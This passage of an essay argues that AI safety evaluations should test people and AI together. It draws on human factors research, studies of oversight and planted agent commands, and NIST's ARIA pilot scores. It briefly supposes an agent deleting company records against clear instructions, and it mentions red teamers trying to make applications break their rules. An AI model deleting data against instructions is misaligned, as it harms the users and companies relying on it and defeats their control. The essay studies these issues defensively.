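Some dangers also do not depend on a user's mistake. An agent that deletes a company's records against clear instructions is dangerous however well the user understands it, and a test without users can reveal this quickly. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, distinguishes safety with respect to a system's own states, to attackers and to the people it interacts with. Only the last of these clearly requires tests with people.

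But even when the user did nothing wrong, the amount of harm can depend on how soon someone steps in, as in Carlucci and colleagues' example of a slow approval procedure. Testing the model could show that the agent sometimes deletes records, but not how many it would delete before anyone stopped it.

### Time, money and rules

Human trials are slow. Researchers need ethics approval and participants, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, while a developer can run a set of test questions on every version of a model. The Swedish screening trial reported its main result almost five years after the first women took part. If a trial of a language model took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the model when the results came out.

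Cost alone does not explain the neglect, though. Anthropic could afford more than a thousand testers for its experiment with planted commands. Makers of medical devices routinely pay for user tests because regulators expect them. A test with 15 people could also fit into most release schedules. *Science of Safe AI* suggests that the AI industry gives safety less priority because safety is hard to make money from.

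Developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues similarly said that publishing information on matters such as their data and labour practices had low priority unless it helped to sell the product or comply with rules. The interviews did not concern user tests, but the incentives are probably similar. The lack of a requirement may therefore matter more than the cost. The comparison with medical devices is not conclusive, because a pump also stays on the market longer than a language model, so its maker gets more use out of each test.

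### Whose job is it?

Weidinger and Isaac propose that model developers do most of the capability testing, companies that build applications do most of the testing with users, and governments and other outside groups mainly study the effects on society. This arrangement suits model developers such as Google DeepMind, where both worked, but it is also reasonable because a company that builds an app for hospitals should know more about nurses than a model developer does.

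Evaluating a whole system is difficult because an application may combine parts from several companies, each of which can see and control only its own. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report, turning a passing moment of stress into an official case. Someone who tested only the language model would see a sensible reply to a person in crisis.

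Companies that build applications may also be unable or unwilling to test them thoroughly. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, note that these companies may trust the model they build on, and that most people who can do expert testing at scale work for AI labs. The model's developer can then leave user testing to the application company, while that company assumes the developer has already made the model safe. The human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act should make this responsibility clearer for high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet.

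### Separate fields and separate words

*Science of Safe AI* lists human-AI interaction as one of four "distinct communities" whose ideas AI safety needs, alongside machine learning theory, foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and formal methods such as model checking. Most of the funded researchers came from formal methods or from engineering fields such as control theory, so the workshop's organisers invited many specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to bring in other perspectives. This is only one workshop, but it suggests how researchers can recognise that human interaction matters and still seek help from other fields.

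Another obstacle is that people who can build a benchmark may not know enough about human behaviour to decide what it should measure, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026).

Researchers also use different words for the same thing. Human factors specialists speak of a joint system, Weidinger and colleagues of a "human–AI dyad", and Kulveit and colleagues of "cyborg" systems. A search for one term can easily miss work that uses another. Even a shared word may not help. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes "sociotechnical" as a trending word in AI that has often lost much of the meaning it had in the studies of coal mining.

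Some of the apparent neglect therefore arises because the work goes by other names. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a test of whether AI helps people build a biological weapon is essentially an evaluation of a human-AI team, except that success is the bad outcome. Research on human oversight also evaluates people and AI together. One branch, *scalable oversight*, seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided, often by giving the supervisors AI assistance. This problem was the subject of the experiment in which 416 people judged agents' plans with and without a model's help.

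However, Vaccaro and colleagues observe that many safety evaluations use people only to assess a model's outputs, which does not test the joint system. For example, Google asked experts to judge whether its Gemini models accurately answered 50 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The exercise did not show what a novice could have done with the answers.

These lines of work also use different measures. Uplift studies usually report how many people complete a task, while oversight experiments report how many mistakes people catch. Neither result shows what participants believed the AI would do, which a designer needs to know to fix mode confusion.

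### The case for change

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues cited Lazar and Nelson among the researchers who had identified a "sociotechnical gap", which arises when evaluators judge an AI system's safety only by its technical parts. Raji and Dobbe reached a similar conclusion from real incidents, where the usual vocabulary of AI safety described only part of what had gone wrong. Khlaaf argued that a risk assessment needs to define the setting in which a system will be used, as engineers do when they specify the roads and conditions for an automated car.

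Weidinger and colleagues base their argument on the history of safety engineering. Early methods checked each part or step of a process separately, which suited industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. These methods were not enough once people and software could interact in many different ways, so later methods such as STPA look at the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators of generative AI to make the same change.

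This argument supports testing people and AI together, but does not show that the tests need a method of their own. The case for a shared method is that researchers repeatedly leave out something essential, such as a test of the AI alone or a count of the harmless commands that people refuse. A shared method could require these measurements, along with planted mistakes and a check of what users believe about the system.

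Another reason Kulveit and colleagues want change is that benchmarks influence what developers build. Benchmarks mostly reward confident answers, so a model gets little credit for asking a clarifying question or admitting that it is unsure. This matters for safety, as in Hua and colleagues' test, where a patient had skipped an insulin injection and the model needed to ask about medication before giving advice. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will replace workers, but someone who does not share this worry can still want safety tests with users.

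They suggest starting with software. Participants would fix real faults in open-source programs under one of four conditions: alone, with an AI in real time, with an AI that works separately and hands over its results, or with the AI doing everything. Researchers would measure how good the repairs were, how long they took, and how often participants were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. Participants would also solve other problems without AI before and after the session, which could show whether they had learned something or lost skill.

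This would test usefulness well, and the four conditions would supply the comparisons that most studies lack. To test safety well, researchers would probably also have to plant some dangerous suggestions, since ordinary repairs might produce too few.

### Would the old methods still work?

A sceptic can reply that human factors methods suit trained operators and machines that stay the same for years. Sarter and Woods could write questions with known answers because the flight computer had a fixed set of modes, and their findings stayed relevant for as long as airlines flew the aircraft. A chatbot has no complete list of behaviours, its users are untrained, and its developer may replace the model before the study comes out. Researchers in the original fields also still argue about what workload ratings mean and have no accepted measure of mode awareness for drivers. If regulators required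 such tests for AI, companies might spend a lot of money on results that nobody could interpret.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that established measures of trust, mental effort and shared awareness would not work for a public ranking with hundreds of remote and often anonymous submissions, because they rely on surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud. Researchers could look for signs of trust in the logs instead, but they would first have to show that these signs measure trust. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* adds that two teams may appear to use the same benchmark while testing different kinds of interaction, because the published instructions leave out important details.

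The point about training is the easiest to answer, because the FDA's guidance covers patients who use devices at home, and most studies of mode confusion in cars involve ordinary drivers. Rapid change is a more serious problem, but a test can be reused after its results go out of date. For example, Anthropic could plant the same dangerous commands in sessions with each new version of Claude Code. Some findings about people may also last, such as their loss of attention during long, repetitive checks.

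Simulated users are a less convincing way to reduce costs. Kulveit and colleagues recommend them only for early screening, because they probably underrepresent tiredness, emotions and biased thinking, all common reasons people miss a machine's mistakes. In the Oxford trial, simulated users also did much better than real ones.

This objection is a good reason not to give a model a single score for how safe people are with it. It is less persuasive against tests of specific failures, such as whether users notice a planted command or know when an agent will ask for permission. These tests have clear right answers, so researchers can score them without a theory of trust.

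### When agents work alone

Human supervision may also matter less as agents do more work by themselves, and researchers could end up perfecting tests of a safeguard that companies no longer use. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught hardly anything that the checking program missed, so improving the program would probably do far more good than studying the people.

However, only a test with people could show how little their approval did to stop dangerous commands. A company that had tested only the agent might have kept relying on its users to stop such commands. A joint evaluation can therefore justify removing the person from a step.

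People also continue to decide what an agent may do, judge its results and respond when it gets stuck. When Claude Code leaves auto mode and asks for approval again, the situation resembles a takeover in a car, because the user may not have looked at the session for an hour. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the less often such moments occur, the less prepared people will be for them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even driverless cars, which need thorough tests of their own, still share the road with human drivers and have operators who monitor the fleet.

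This reply is weaker when an agent can do serious damage before anyone can react, because better knowledge of its supervisors will not make their supervision effective. Evaluators should then concentrate on the model and the software that restricts it. Joint evaluation would still matter for choosing those restrictions, but it would be a smaller part of the safety work.

### NIST's ARIA programme

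The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, has tried to put some of these ideas into practice. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for a pilot. NIST wanted ARIA to fill gaps in measuring how AI affects society and to inform the US AI Safety Institute's work.

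*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three harmless tasks in place of more dangerous ones. An application that discussed television series had to avoid spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect users' diets and preferences, as a stand-in for avoiding risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid confidently inventing facts.

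NIST tested the applications in three ways. In *model testing*, it gave them a fixed set of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In *field testing*, people used them for the intended task until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators also judged the conversations. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

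Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled in the red teaming, which was open to any adult living in the US. The published example results are based on fewer people. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, used ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and judgements of 196 sessions, to score three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application is unreliable or unsuited to its purpose. The last column is a simple average of the five items that annotators scored in both field testing and model testing, calculated from figures that NIST (2025) published:

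| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, same five items as model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

Someone who saw only the model tests would have worried most about the meal planner and hardly at all about the travel planner. With ordinary users, the meal planner scored much better and the other two scored worse. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner's results may have differed because users missed problems that annotators noticed, the application struggled with automated prompts, or the prompts did not resemble real use.

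On the same five items (last column), the television application's score rose only from 2.29 to 2.88. Most of its apparent deterioration in field testing came from questions that the model tests did not include, such as whether users were satisfied. The scores have no margins of error, and NIST warns against comparing the applications because each performed a different task.

Another difference in the television results bears on whether users notice mistakes. Field testers gave the application a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, but annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules in field testing. The testers may have overlooked some spoilers, but the annotators also counted it as a violation when the application withheld harmless information, which the testers' question did not cover. In 111 of the pilot's 741 initial judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators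 themselves could not tell.

ARIA took a substantial step by bringing real users into a government evaluation of AI, but the pilot did not test whether people were safer with the applications. It had no comparison group that planned meals without AI, and its questionnaire covered how likely people were to cook the recommended meal, but not whether they checked it for allergens. To test the meal planner and its users as a joint system, NIST could plant an unsuitable ingredient in some recipes and record how many users notice it.

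Since the pilot, NIST has continued the programme with a planning manual, published in September 2026, that explains the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. ARIA does not certify products, so no company has to pass it. Other groups have used parts of the approach. For example, Singapore's media authority ran a red-teaming exercise with participants from nine countries in late 2024.

NIST is also working on tests without users. In February, Smith (2026) reported on draft guidance for automated testing of language models in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that such guidance could miss important features of the finished product, including which sources it cites and whether its safety mechanisms hold. In July, NIST (2026) announced a programme in which developers can volunteer their models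 for testing on unseen data.

A third project, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released for comment in August, describes how an organisation can assemble an evaluation to suit its own objectives. A hospital could use it to test nurses together with an AI system or to test the AI system alone.
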